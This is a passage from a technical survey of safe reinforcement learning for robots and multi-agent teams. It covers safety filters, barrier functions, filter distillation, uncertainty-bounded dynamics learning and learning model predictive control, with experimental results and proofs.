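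where a ranges over all actions. In the original problem, the term to maximise is r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], and a ranges over the safe actions only. But as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) takes exactly the safe ones as its values. It never takes an unsafe value, by the first condition, and it misses no safe one, by the second. Both equations therefore have the same maximum, and since γ is less than 1, they have the same unique solution. Any policy also earns in the filtered process exactly what its executed actions earn in the real one.

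The proof doesn't require the filter to pick the nearest safe action. A filter that replaces every unsafe action with full braking is also perfect, as long as braking is safe and the filter passes every safe action unchanged. The choice of replacement can affect how fast the learner improves, but not the best return it can reach.

The theorem also explains how training can resolve some deadlocks. Zhang, Singh and colleagues note in *FAITH* (2026) that a fixed policy can be suboptimal once a filter corrects it, because the filter ignores the return. A policy trained with the filter in place gets no reward while it stands still, so training can push it toward proposing a detour.

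A filtered learner should be compared with the best safe policy, which may have a much lower return than the best policy overall. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kushwaha and Biron trained a simulated running robot under a speed limit. Its return was 2,710 with a filter and 10,194 without any constraint, but the unconstrained robot broke the limit in 98% of steps. A learner penalized for speeding instead of filtered had a return of 2,751, so nearly all of the loss came from the speed limit rather than the filter.

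### A test with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A two-wheeled car had to drive to a goal among pillars, or circle as fast as possible inside a square of walls. The filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned backup policy. If the simulated car stopped safely, the filter allowed the action. Otherwise, the backup policy took over.

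In five training runs per task, the car never touched a wall or pillar. On the goal task, its final return matched that of unfiltered soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. On the circling task, it learned faster and ended with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered learner hits the walls because it pursues speed, which ends its runs, while a filtered learner spends that time on useful driving. A filter that needed less computation, because it used a neural network's estimate of safety instead of simulating, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

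The zero violations were counted only while the driving policy trained. The filter's networks had already trained for 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as the goal task allowed. The filter was also not perfect in the theorem's sense, because its learned backup policy may fail to stop the car in some states where a better one could, and the filter would then reject safe actions. This did not noticeably reduce the return on these two tasks.

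### When the filter is too strict or too lax

The theorem assumes that the designer knows the largest invariant safe set. Oh and colleagues note that computing this set exactly does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and two robots on a flat floor have eight. Real filters therefore use a smaller set, an estimate, or both.

If the filter uses a smaller invariant safe set Ω, the same proof works with Ω in place of Ω*. The learner can then match the best policy that stays in Ω, so any loss of return is due entirely to the filter's extra caution. For example, the predictive filter with a five-step plan limited an agent to 1.5 m/s. If the agent could safely travel at 2 m/s, it would need a third more time for every long trip, however well it learned.

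If the estimated set is too large in places, the filter lets unsafe actions through and the safety claim fails. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a filter that is itself a neural network. They state that the guarantee does not cover the controller they deploy, because the network only approximates a perfect filter. In simulation, their 29-joint humanoid robot had to walk while staying clear of a protected region. With the filter, it had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without one.

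In some problems, the largest invariant safe set is known but allows no useful behavior. In the drone example, every move can fail, so the best safe policy leaves the drones at their base, and a learner with a perfect safety filter will match that policy.

Runs must also start in the safe set. A hard push can move a robot outside this set, where no safe action exists and the perfect filter is undefined. In such states, Zhang and colleagues train their filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm. After a strong push, their humanoid stopped balancing and fell away from the person it had to protect.

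### When the world changes

The theorem also assumes that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change. Kushwaha and Biron trained drones with a barrier filter and found no violations of the constraints the filter protected. When they made the drone in the three-dimensional tasks 5% heavier, it fell below its minimum altitude in every episode. The drone's thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used half of the available correction. They then gave the filter a physical model of the original drone with prediction errors 10 to 1,000 times smaller, but the heavier drone still failed every time.

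Learning can undermine a filter even if the controlled system stays the same. Kushwaha and Biron set safety margins that covered about 95% of the model's errors under the policy that had collected the data. On one drone task, the same margins covered a median of 31% of the errors under trained policies, because these policies chose actions on which the model had hardly any data. Continually improving the filter during training avoids this, but each change to the filter also changes the control problem the learner is trying to solve.

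### Joint filters, local filters and learning teammates

The theorem covers a joint filter if one learner controls the whole team. The proof changes only in that the state and action become the joint state and joint action. The team doesn't need shared randomness, because a hard constraint only removes actions from each state and leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, in which deterministic policies can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. But a joint filter needs every agent's state and proposed action before any agent can move.

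Separate local filters avoid this exchange, but their lists of permitted actions exclude some safe joint actions, as at the junction. Adalat and colleagues point out that the best joint policy may need such coordinated actions. When agents see only part of the state, suitable local lists may be hard to find. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes earlier work that uses a logic solver to decide whether such lists exist.

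Splitting a barrier constraint in half also rules out some safe joint actions. If one learner trains the whole team through these local filters, the proof still applies to the joint actions that remain. The team can reach the best return that the local filters permit, which may be well below the best safe return.

The theorem no longer applies when each agent learns separately, because an agent's teammates are then part of its environment and their behaviour changes as they learn. At the doorway, robot 1 may learn to wait because robot 2 always rushes in, while robot 2 learns to wait because robot 1 used to rush in. A joint filter makes each agent's environment even less predictable, because the size of its correction to one agent's action depends on the actions the others propose.

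A sound filter protects a team of independent learners as well as it protects a single learner, because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the proposed actions are chosen. The claims about convergence and performance don't hold for such a team, which may never converge or may converge to a joint policy in which every agent waits.

### Many proposals, one executed action

Even for a single agent, the theorem does not establish how long learning takes. It is also limited by existing convergence proofs, which mostly cover simpler algorithms than the neural-network learners in these experiments. Filters cause a particular difficulty for these learners.

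An agent 0.5 m from a wall can command any speed from −2 to 2 m/s. With α = 2 per second, the filter lets it approach at up to 1 m/s and reduces every higher command to 1 m/s, so a quarter of all possible commands have the same effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and proves that a critic with perfect estimates gives all these commands the same value. Many learners improve their policy by following the slope of the critic's estimates. That slope is zero across these commands, so a policy that proposes 1.8 m/s gets no signal to slow down.

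Kushwaha and Biron found that a safety filter can stop learning altogether when it maps many actions to one. In their experiments with a cart that balances a pole, 4 of 10 training runs failed to learn, with returns between 8 and 32, against about 136 for the others. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimates then differed by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

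The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction, such as w‖a − φ(s, a)‖². Proposals closer to the safe range then score better, which restores the slope. The penalty doesn't change the best return a filtered policy can achieve, because the policy can always propose the safe action and incur no penalty. All four failed runs recovered with w = 0.3, but one recovered only partially with w = 1. Markgraf and colleagues also found that a large penalty made a pendulum controller considerably worse. A likely reason is that a learner exploring at random near the boundary keeps being penalized for accidental crossings, so it stays further away than it needs to.

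Another approach treats the filter as the last layer of the policy and computes how each executed action changes with the proposed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this has the same optimal return as the usual approach. In the wall example, however, a small change in the command does not change the executed speed, so the signal still vanishes. With suitable extra terms in training, this approach typically matched or beat the usual one for deterministic policies, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

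### Why a policy trained behind a filter needs it

While the filter is in place, the critic's equal values for 1 m/s and 2 m/s are correct. Once engineers remove the filter, an agent that commands 2 m/s hits the wall. The critic's value for that command is then too high, and training included no crashes that could have corrected it.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a single simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The method combines a barrier filter during training with two extra reward terms, one penalising proposed actions that violate the barrier condition and the other penalising the distance between proposed actions and executed ones. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test environments.

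| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and additional reward terms (CBF-RL) | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Additional reward terms only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A robot trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a robot that had never had one. The additional reward terms solved most of this problem, and they worked almost as well without the filter in training. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be due to chance, though it grew to about 4 percentage points when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter mainly helped by preventing violations during training, and policies trained with it also converged faster.

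Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way. Without a filter, it walked around obstacles that its speed commands would have driven it into, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high on which an ordinary policy stumbled. Their theorem bounds the error from finite time steps only while the filter is active, so it provides no guarantee for a policy that runs without one.

### Teaching the filter's corrections to each agent

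A team has more reason than a single robot to remove its safety filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that the filter's joint barrier program takes 16.9 ms for 20 agents, a third of the control period, not counting the time agents need to send their states to the central computer. They use this joint filter only in training. Afterwards, each agent runs its own policy, which takes 0.6 ms and uses only what the agent senses within 2.5 or 3 m.

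The method avoids overvaluing unsafe proposals by using implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only actions the team has executed. The policy then imitates these actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. Because the filter has corrected all of these actions, the policy is never trained to imitate an unsafe one.

A filtered team almost never gets into near-collisions, so the data contains very few of them. The method therefore creates such states by placing simulated agents within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or each other, moving towards it. In each state, the filter computes how to correct a simple controller that heads for the goal, and the policy learns to reproduce the filter's outputs, called labels. Training one program to imitate another in this way is called distillation. No agent executes the policy's own action in these states, so the additional training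 causes no collisions.

### From the training loss to the chance of a collision

Gadipudi and colleagues use a chain of inequalities to link the success of this imitation to safety. Their proofs apply to agents that set their speed directly.

The distillation loss L is the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the filter's labels, with each difference divided by the largest command, u_max, before squaring. The label error e is the undivided difference for the whole team in one state, in m/s. For n active agents, the average of e² is at most n·u_max²·L.

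The violation ν is the amount by which a policy breaks the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh. If the condition allows h to shrink at up to 1 m/s and the policy shrinks it at 1.3 m/s, ν is 0.3 m/s. The labels satisfy the condition, so a policy close to them can break it only slightly. ν is at most e for obstacles and walls, and at most √2·e for a pair of agents, because their two errors can add up.

In each time step Δt, the barrier function then obeys

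h(t + Δt) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h(t) − Δt·ν.

With α = 3 per second and steps of 0.05 s, as in the experiments, the effect of every earlier error shrinks by 15% per step. If the violation never exceeds ν, the errors add up to at most Δt·ν(1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …) = ν/α. A team that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore always has

h ≥ −ν/α.

By design, h is zero when two agents are still 20 cm apart. If the policy violates the condition by up to 0.3 m/s, h can fall to −0.1 m but no further, so the agents stay at least 10 cm apart. At h = −0.1 m, the condition requires the gap to grow at 0.3 m/s, and a violation of 0.3 m/s leaves it constant. This bound holds for runs of any length. Two agents can collide only if the violation exceeds 0.6 m/s at some point. For obstacles, where the margin is 7.5 cm, the threshold is 0.225 m/s.

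A trained policy has no fixed upper limit on its violations, so the last inequality concerns probabilities. If ρ is the margin, the probability of a collision on a given constraint at a given step is at most

C·E[ν²]/(αρ)².

The average is over the states used for distillation. C comes from a coverage assumption, which requires that the deployed team visit any set of states at most C times as often as that set occurs in the distillation data. Without such an assumption, the policy could imitate the filter perfectly in training and then, once deployed, drift into states that were absent from that data.

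This last inequality certifies little in practice. For speed-controlled teams of five with local sensing, L was 0.012 and u_max was 2 m/s, so the average of e² is at most 0.24. With C = 1, the bound on the probability of a collision between two given agents at a single step is 2 × 0.24/0.36, or 133%, which rules out nothing. The policies violated the barrier condition by a root mean square of about 0.05 m/s, much less than their label errors would allow. Using this measured value instead of the estimate from the loss lowers the bound to 0.7% per step, but the sum over an episode of 1,000 steps is again far above 100%. In tests, these teams had a collision in 0.7% of episodes.

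The coverage assumption is also the first to fail when the team grows. With sixteen agents, the same policies collided in 16% of episodes, and their violations on the states they visited rose from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s. Neither result could be predicted from the training loss alone, which was unchanged. The loss is more informative within a setting. Across 21 speed-controlled policies, those with a higher loss generally collided more often, and one trained among eight obstacles had a high loss and collided in 98% of episodes.

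No local policy can reproduce the filter's labels exactly, because the label for one agent depends on what its neighbour proposes, which the agent cannot see. Each agent can instead satisfy its own half of the constraint. If every agent keeps the violation of its half below 0.3 m/s, no two agents collide. An agent can compute this violation from its own action and sensor readings, so it could monitor the condition during operation.

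The guarantee is weaker for agents that control their acceleration. The bound on h contains an additional error that shrinks as the time step gets shorter. At a time step of 0.05 s, this error used up 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin in a simulated worst case, in which agents approached at an angle. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on experiments for these agents, which include all the large teams and real drones described below.

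### How the teams did without a filter

With local sensing, the distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, of which 1,200 involved a team of three agents and the rest a single agent among obstacles. Each combination of dynamics, team size and obstacles had 300 episodes, and zero collisions in 300 episodes is compatible with a collision rate of up to 1% at 95% confidence. In the hardest setting, with three acceleration-controlled agents and four obstacles, 93% of agents reached their goals, compared with only 95% under the filter itself.

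Policies with global sensing did worse than those with local sensing. With three agents and four obstacles, agents with global sensing collided in 7% to 8% of episodes because they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles, while agents with local sensing waited.

The next table shows what each part of the method contributed. The agents were acceleration-controlled and trained in teams of three. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, first in teams of three and then in teams of sixteen using the same policies. The last column gives the share of agents that reached their goals in the teams of sixteen.

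| Training | Collisions, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals reached, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with filter | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning with filter | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Implicit Q-learning avoids action aliasing and SAC does not, so the difference between 98.3% and 8.0% supports action aliasing as the explanation. But distillation matters more, since it eliminated collisions in three-agent teams with either learner, and without it every episode with sixteen agents ended in at least one collision. Distillation alone was the safest option for sixteen agents, but the resulting policy cannot improve on the corrected simple controller it imitates. Giving the reward more influence raised the share of goals reached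 by three-agent teams to 98%, but also raised the collision rate with sixteen agents to 36%.

These larger teams had to cross the centre of the arena at once. With random starts and goals, collisions occurred in less than 1% of episodes for teams of up to sixteen agents and in 3.3% for teams of twenty. Teams of up to eight had no collisions in either layout.

Gadipudi and colleagues also adapted CBF-RL to teams. It matched their method for a single speed-controlled agent. With three acceleration-controlled agents and no filter, collisions occurred in 23% to 67% of episodes, and with four obstacles few agents reached their goals. Even with the filter on, only 0% to 13% reached them. The additional reward terms penalise approaching an obstacle or teammate, which every route does in a crowd. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CBF-RL, because Gadipudi and colleagues chose the weight of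 these terms by testing three values with one training run each, and favoured few collisions over goals reached.

In the final test, three or five small quadrotors flew at a fixed height among obstacles, using a motion-capture system instead of their own sensors. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. With one failure in 18 flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. In the failed flight, two drones met in a narrow opening between obstacles. They followed their commands accurately, but the policy steered them towards each other until they touched.

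## Learning the dynamics while respecting constraints

The guarantees of shields and barrier filters depend on the model of the dynamics, as Kushwaha and Biron showed with a slightly heavier drone. Garg and colleagues list known dynamics as a requirement of both shields and learned certificates. A designer who doesn't know the dynamics exactly can assume the worst case within a stated bound on the model's error, which keeps the team safe but slows it down. Measurements can then justify a smaller bound, which improves performance without adding risk. iCCA also updated its model from experience, but it used the best estimate without a bound on the error.

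### How a smaller error bound allows more speed

In the earlier barrier example, two agents are h = 0.5 m apart and α = 2 per second, so the gap may shrink at up to αh = 1 m/s. Suppose that wind or wheel slip can make the agents close up to w = 0.3 m/s faster than commanded. The filter must then limit the commanded closing speed to

αh − w = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 m/s.

If measurements establish that this drift never exceeds 0.1 m/s, the limit rises to 0.9 m/s. The guarantee is the same in both cases.

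The margin restricts the agents most at close range. With a drift bound of 0.3 m/s, the limit on commanded closing speed reaches zero at a gap of w/α = 15 cm, and at smaller gaps the agents must back away. With a bound of 0.1 m/s, this happens at 5 cm. If there is no drift, agents that close as fast as the filter permits take 0.97 s to reduce the gap from 0.5 m to 0.2 m under the larger bound, and 0.55 s under the smaller one.

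The safety guarantee no longer holds if the assumed bound on drift is too small. If the filter assumes at most 0.1 m/s but the drift is actually 0.3 m/s, the gap shrinks at up to αh + 0.2 m/s, and the agents can collide after 0.9 s.

If the drift is constant and each measurement has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, about 11 measurements determine it to within 0.3 m/s at 95% confidence. Getting to within 0.1 m/s takes about 96, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. The filter can correct for the estimated drift and needs a margin only for the remaining error. More data cannot remove the random part of the drift, such as gusts. Schoellig and colleagues therefore combine model error and outside disturbances in one term, and the bound has to cover both.

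The same reasoning applies to the probabilities in a finite model, which some of the shields discussed earlier estimate pessimistically. If 5 of 100 independent moves failed, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true failure rate below about 17% with 95% confidence. If 500 of 10,000 failed, the upper bound would be about 6%.

In a team, each agent can learn its own margin. If the two agents each contribute up to 0.15 m/s of drift and take half of the barrier constraint, each may command 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 m/s towards the other. If one agent learns a tighter drift bound of 0.05 m/s, it may command 0.45 m/s without having to inform the other.

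### Gaussian processes and their uncertainty bands

A single bound for all states is wasteful if the team knows some regions better than others. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function, such as the drift at each location, together with a standard deviation for each prediction. It requires a kernel k(z, z′), which states how strongly the function's values at two points z and z′ are correlated before any measurement. After one measurement y at the point z₁, with noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction at z is

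- mean: k(z, z₁)·y / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ²)
- variance: k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ²)

With more measurements, matrices replace the single numbers. For example, let the kernel be 0.09·exp(−d²/2L²), where d is the distance between two points and the length scale L is 1 m. The drift then has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s everywhere before any measurement. Suppose an agent measures a drift of 0.2 m/s with σ = 0.1 m/s.

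| Distance from the measurement | Predicted drift | Standard deviation | Margin of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.18 m/s | 0.09 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.11 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.00 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.60 m/s |

The margin is small where the agent has taken measurements and returns to its original size further away. The agent can therefore explore cautiously by moving a short distance outside the measured region and taking measurements there, which extends the region where the margin is small.

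These bands are reliable only if the kernel and the noise level are right. Suppose the designer sets L to 10 m although the drift varies over 1 m. Three metres from the measurement, the model predicts 0.17 m/s with a margin of 0.25 m/s instead of 0.60 m/s. The true drift lies outside this supposed 95% band about 47% of the time. Underestimating the noise level has a similar effect. If σ is set to 0.01 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s, the margin at the measured point falls to 0.02 m/s, and the band contains the true drift only about one time in six.

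Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car on bumpy ground. The ground's height follows a cosine wave, and one stretch has no measurements. A Gaussian process with settings fitted to the data gave wider uncertainty bands there than a simpler model that already contained the right periodic functions. The simpler model predicted the stretch well. When the Gaussian process's settings or the simpler model's functions were wrong, the predictions were biased and the bands too narrow. Measurements from outside the stretch may not reveal such an error.

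Safe exploration needs bands that hold at all locations and all times at once. Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control*, use a theorem that provides this with probability at least 1 − δ if each band extends

B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

standard deviations to either side. Here γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided, and B limits the size and roughness of the unknown function as measured by the kernel. The designer has to supply B in advance. It amounts to an assumption about places where no agent has been.

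Planning several steps ahead adds further approximations. A Gaussian process predicts one step, so the planner has to feed each uncertain prediction into the next. Schoellig and colleagues note that common methods approximate the resulting distributions and sometimes ignore the correlation between successive errors. Computation time also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data increases it eightfold.

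The data problem is worse for teams whose agents affect one another's movements, as when one drone flies through air pushed down by another, because the model must cover the joint state and actions of all the agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) names this growth in dimensions and the coupling between agents as the obstacles to extending such single-agent methods to teams.

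### Exploring safely as a team

Prajapat and colleagues avoid high dimensions by learning only functions of location. In their main example, three drones monitor gorilla nests in a sanctuary where bad weather makes some areas unsafe. The density of nests and the extent of the bad weather are initially unknown, so the drones measure both as they fly and pool their measurements in two Gaussian processes.

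Each drone covers the cells near it, and a cell that two drones cover counts only once, so an additional drone adds less coverage when more drones are already in place. For objectives with this property, placing the drones one at a time, each where it adds the most, achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage. Guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard in general.

The team's algorithm, SafeMaC, treats a cell as safe only if the data prove it. Let q be a safety score that is non-negative in safe cells and changes by at most 0.5 per metre. If the lower end of the band for q is 0.4 in some cell, every cell within 0.8 m must be safe. A drone must also be able to reach the new cell and return through safe cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

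1. Choose a position for each drone among all cells that could still be safe, using the upper end of the band for the nest density.
2. Pick a target for each drone, the cell in its area with the most uncertain density.
3. If a target is not yet provably safe, measure the safety score in safe cells near it until the data either prove it safe or rule it out.
4. Stop when the team knows which cells in the chosen areas are safe and the remaining uncertainty about density is below a tolerance.

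The optimism in step 1 directs exploration to places that could improve coverage, but drones never enter a cell based on optimism alone.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the drones visit only safe cells and within finite time cover at least 63% of what the best safe positions would cover, minus the tolerance. The comparison leaves out areas that a drone could reach only through barely safe cells. Halving the tolerance on density more than quadruples the number of measurements in the bound.

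This is a rare case of a team with guarantees for both safety during learning and final performance. The safety constraint covers only each drone's location, so the theorem doesn't rule out collisions between drones. A separate filter would have to keep them apart, and its detours might keep them from reaching their targets. The theorem also assumes that moves succeed, that the first cells are safe and that the safety score never changes, although real storms move. All drones must finish their measurements before any starts the next round.

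In simulations on a grid of 900 cells, SafeMaC needed up to 50% fewer measurements to reach about the same coverage as a method that first explored the entire safe region. A method that never explored the constraint deliberately got stuck at lower coverage. These tests used a fixed band of three standard deviations instead of the width in the theorem. If the model is right, the true safety score lies below this band in about one of the 900 cells on average. The error is dangerous only if the algorithm also classifies that cell as safe. Prajapat and colleagues report that this width was enough in practice.

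### Reusing the states of earlier runs

Many teams repeat the same task, such as carrying goods along the same route. Each successful run then provides, without statistical inference, a proven path to the goal that meets the constraints from every state it passed through. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, use these paths to improve a controller from run to run.

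Model predictive control plans N steps ahead, executes the first action and then plans again. The predictive safety filter described earlier works the same way but minimises the change to a learner's action. Learning model predictive control minimises the cost of the task itself. Let ℓ(x, u) be the cost of one step, for example 1 for every step until the goal. The controller solves

minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + Q(xₙ), with n = N,

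subject to the model, the constraints and the condition that the plan ends in S. The terminal set S contains all states from earlier successful runs. The terminal cost Q(x) is the lowest cost that any of these runs still incurred from state x to the goal.

Suppose the first run took 10 steps and the controller plans three steps ahead. If it can reach in three steps a state that the first run reached in five, the new plan takes 3 + 5 = 8 steps, because the first run needed five more steps from that state. The controller may find more shortcuts as it replans during the run, and it adds the new run's states to the set it uses for the next run.

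Recursive feasibility follows by the same argument as for the predictive safety filter, except that the recorded next action replaces the terminal controller. The proof that the cost never rises from one run to the next compares the new run's cost with the costs of the plans available to it. Let J_old and J_new be the total costs of the previous and new runs, and let P(x) be the lowest planned cost from state x during the new run.

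1. At the start, the first N steps of the previous run are a valid plan. Q at the end of this plan is at most the cost that the previous run still had to pay. The best plan is at least as good, so P(start) ≤ J_old.
2. After each step, the controller can keep the rest of its plan and append the recorded action from the plan's last state. Q at that state already includes the cost of the recorded action and everything after it, so the extended plan costs no more than the old plan minus the step just taken. Hence P(xₜ₊₁) ≤ P(xₜ) − ℓ(xₜ, uₜ).
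3. Adding these inequalities over the whole run shows that the steps together cost at most P(start), since P is never negative.

Therefore J_new ≤ P(start) ≤ J_old. This holds even if the solver is imperfect, as long as it never returns a plan worse than the one the controller already has.

This is the monotonic improvement described in the first section. If the first run comes from the baseline controller, no later run performs worse than the baseline's. It doesn't ensure convergence to the best policy. Rosolia and Borrelli prove optimality only under further conditions, including that the runs settle on one trajectory and that the problem is convex. For non-convex problems, such as driving around an obstacle, the result may be only locally optimal. In their simulation, a car had to get past an obstacle as fast as possible. Its first run took 39 steps, the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16,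 and later runs also took 16.

The proof also requires an exact model, the same start and task each time, and an initial successful run. Rosolia and Borrelli suggest that a race car could produce that run by following the track very slowly. For linear systems, *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) also permits weighted averages of the recorded states, which makes the planning problem much easier to solve. Random disturbances weaken the improvement claim. In *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019), an upper bound on the cost of the undisturbed system doesn't rise from one run to the next, but the cost of an actual run can.

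### What the agents must share

A central controller could apply the same method to a whole team by treating it as one system. *Distributed Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems* (Stürz, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the planning among machines that influence each other. Each machine plans for itself and its neighbours, and they exchange messages until the plans agree.

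The machines must also agree on the weights they use to average the recorded states. Suppose two machines must stay within 0.9 of each other, and at some step both were at position 0 in the first run and at position 2 in the second. If one machine aims for its state from the first run and the other for its state from the second, they end up 2 apart. Each has returned to a state that was safe for it before, but the team has never been in this joint state. With common weights, both machines end up at the same position, somewhere between 0 and 2.

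Under these conditions the distributed problem has the same solution as the central one, so the proof still applies, but only to the team's total cost. In a simulation with three machines, the total fell from 295.6 to 217.0 after one repetition and then slowly to 216.25, the best possible value. Machine 1's cost fell at first, then rose from 87.97 to more than 88.4 because this helped the other two. The proof also relies on exact agreement, which the message exchange approaches only in the limit. A real team has to stop after a finite number of rounds, so it would need a margin for the remaining disagreement.

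In *Trajectory Optimization for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Systems using Decentralized Learning Model Predictive Control*, Zhu, Stürz and colleagues (2020) remove the need for vehicles to communicate during a run. The method applies to vehicles that affect each other only through the risk of collision. Between runs, a coordinator collects all trajectories and computes, for each pair of vehicles and each time step, two parallel lines that separate their recorded positions by a safe distance. In the next run, each vehicle must stay on its own side of these lines at that time step. If no such lines exist, the coordinator discards older runs or considers a shorter stretch of each trajectory until it can find them.

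Each vehicle can then plan alone, because every combination of permitted positions is safe. But the vehicles must use the same clock, since one that runs a second late may still be in a place now assigned to another. The lines can change only between runs, and each vehicle's latest trajectory must remain valid under the new lines, because the improvement proof uses that trajectory as the baseline for the next plan.

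| Version | Exchanged during a run | Exchanged between runs | Cost that cannot rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosolia and Borrelli, one controller | nothing | nothing | cost of the whole system |
| Stürz and colleagues | plans and weights, until they agree | nothing further | total cost of the team |
| Zhu and colleagues | nothing | all trajectories, then new separating lines | each vehicle's time to its goal |

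Zhu and colleagues tested three simulated vehicles that planned separately and whose routes crossed at one point. In the first run, the vehicles went one after another. After six repetitions, they all started at once and steered around each other, and the value of the cost function had fallen from 296 to 50. A central controller reached 48, about 4% lower.

The final trajectories brought some vehicles almost as close together as the constraint allowed. A learner that minimises time uses up any spare distance, so even a small model error could cause a violation. Zhu and colleagues name imperfect models as a subject for future work. Computation speed is another obstacle. Each vehicle's planning problem took 3.35 s on average and the central problem took 20.5 s, while the control step was 0.1 s.

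### Regret bounds for agents that share experience

Regret bounds limit the total return a learner loses compared with the best safe policy. They therefore indicate how many runs it needs, which proofs about learning model predictive control don't. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a regret bound for a single agent that must keep an unknown cost below a threshold at every step. The cost is a linear function of d known features of the state and action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after T actions is at most of order κ√(d³H³T), where H is the number of steps per run and κ depends on the safety constraints. With high probability, the agent never exceeds the threshold while it learns.

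*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) studies a single agent and applies the safety requirement to each run as a whole. The learner's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. It uses a known safe policy when it lacks the data to justify a better one. In one of the paper's proofs, the number of runs that use this safe policy grows only logarithmically.

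Hsu and Pajic (2025), in *Safe Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, extend this kind of result to M agents that share their experience. Their algorithm, Scoop-LSVI, has a total regret of order

κ d^(3/2) H² √(MK)

after K runs by each agent. With M = 1 and T = HK, this equals the bound of Amani and colleagues. The average loss per run shrinks with √(MK), so sixteen agents that share data have a quarter of the average loss of a lone agent after the same number of runs each. If they learned separately, their total regret would grow with M√K instead of √(MK). The algorithm achieves this with little communication.

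"Cooperative" here means only that the agents help each other learn. They act in isolated Markov decision processes, which *Provably Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) calls parallel reinforcement learning. One agent's action never changes another's state, so the constraints can't forbid two agents from colliding or entering a doorway together. The result suits a company whose similar robots work in separate buildings and can learn from each other's experience.

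To cover collisions, the designer could treat the team as a single agent with a joint state, but d would then grow quickly. In the simplest case, with one feature for each combination of state and action, two robots with 100 combinations each have 10,000 joint combinations, so d^(3/2) rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

### Tests on hardware

The team methods with proofs described in this section have been demonstrated only in theory or simulation, but two methods from 2026 have run on real machines. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) extends learning model predictive control to nonlinear systems with random disturbances. A neural network learns the terminal cost from earlier runs, and an adaptive penalty discourages constraint violations. In simulations and hardware experiments, performance improved from run to run while the system stayed within its constraints. The method uses one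 controller for one system, so a team would need the kind of agreement described above.

*Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a real drone and wheeled rover that had to cooperate to land the drone on the rover. Reinforcement learning provided the long-term strategy, and model predictive control turned it into movements the machines could carry out. The drone landed successfully in 100% of trials, compared with 60% when an ordinary neural network replaced the predictive controller.

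The difference supports building a model of the dynamics into a learned policy, but the number of trials determines how low a risk of failure can be inferred from a 100% success rate.

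## Policy updates that raise the team's reward within a cost limit

Constrained policy optimisation limits how much each update may change the policy, because a small change has a predictable effect on both return and cost. Unlike the methods described so far, it uses neither a filter that corrects actions nor a model of the dynamics. It constrains only the expected cost, so single runs may exceed the limit.

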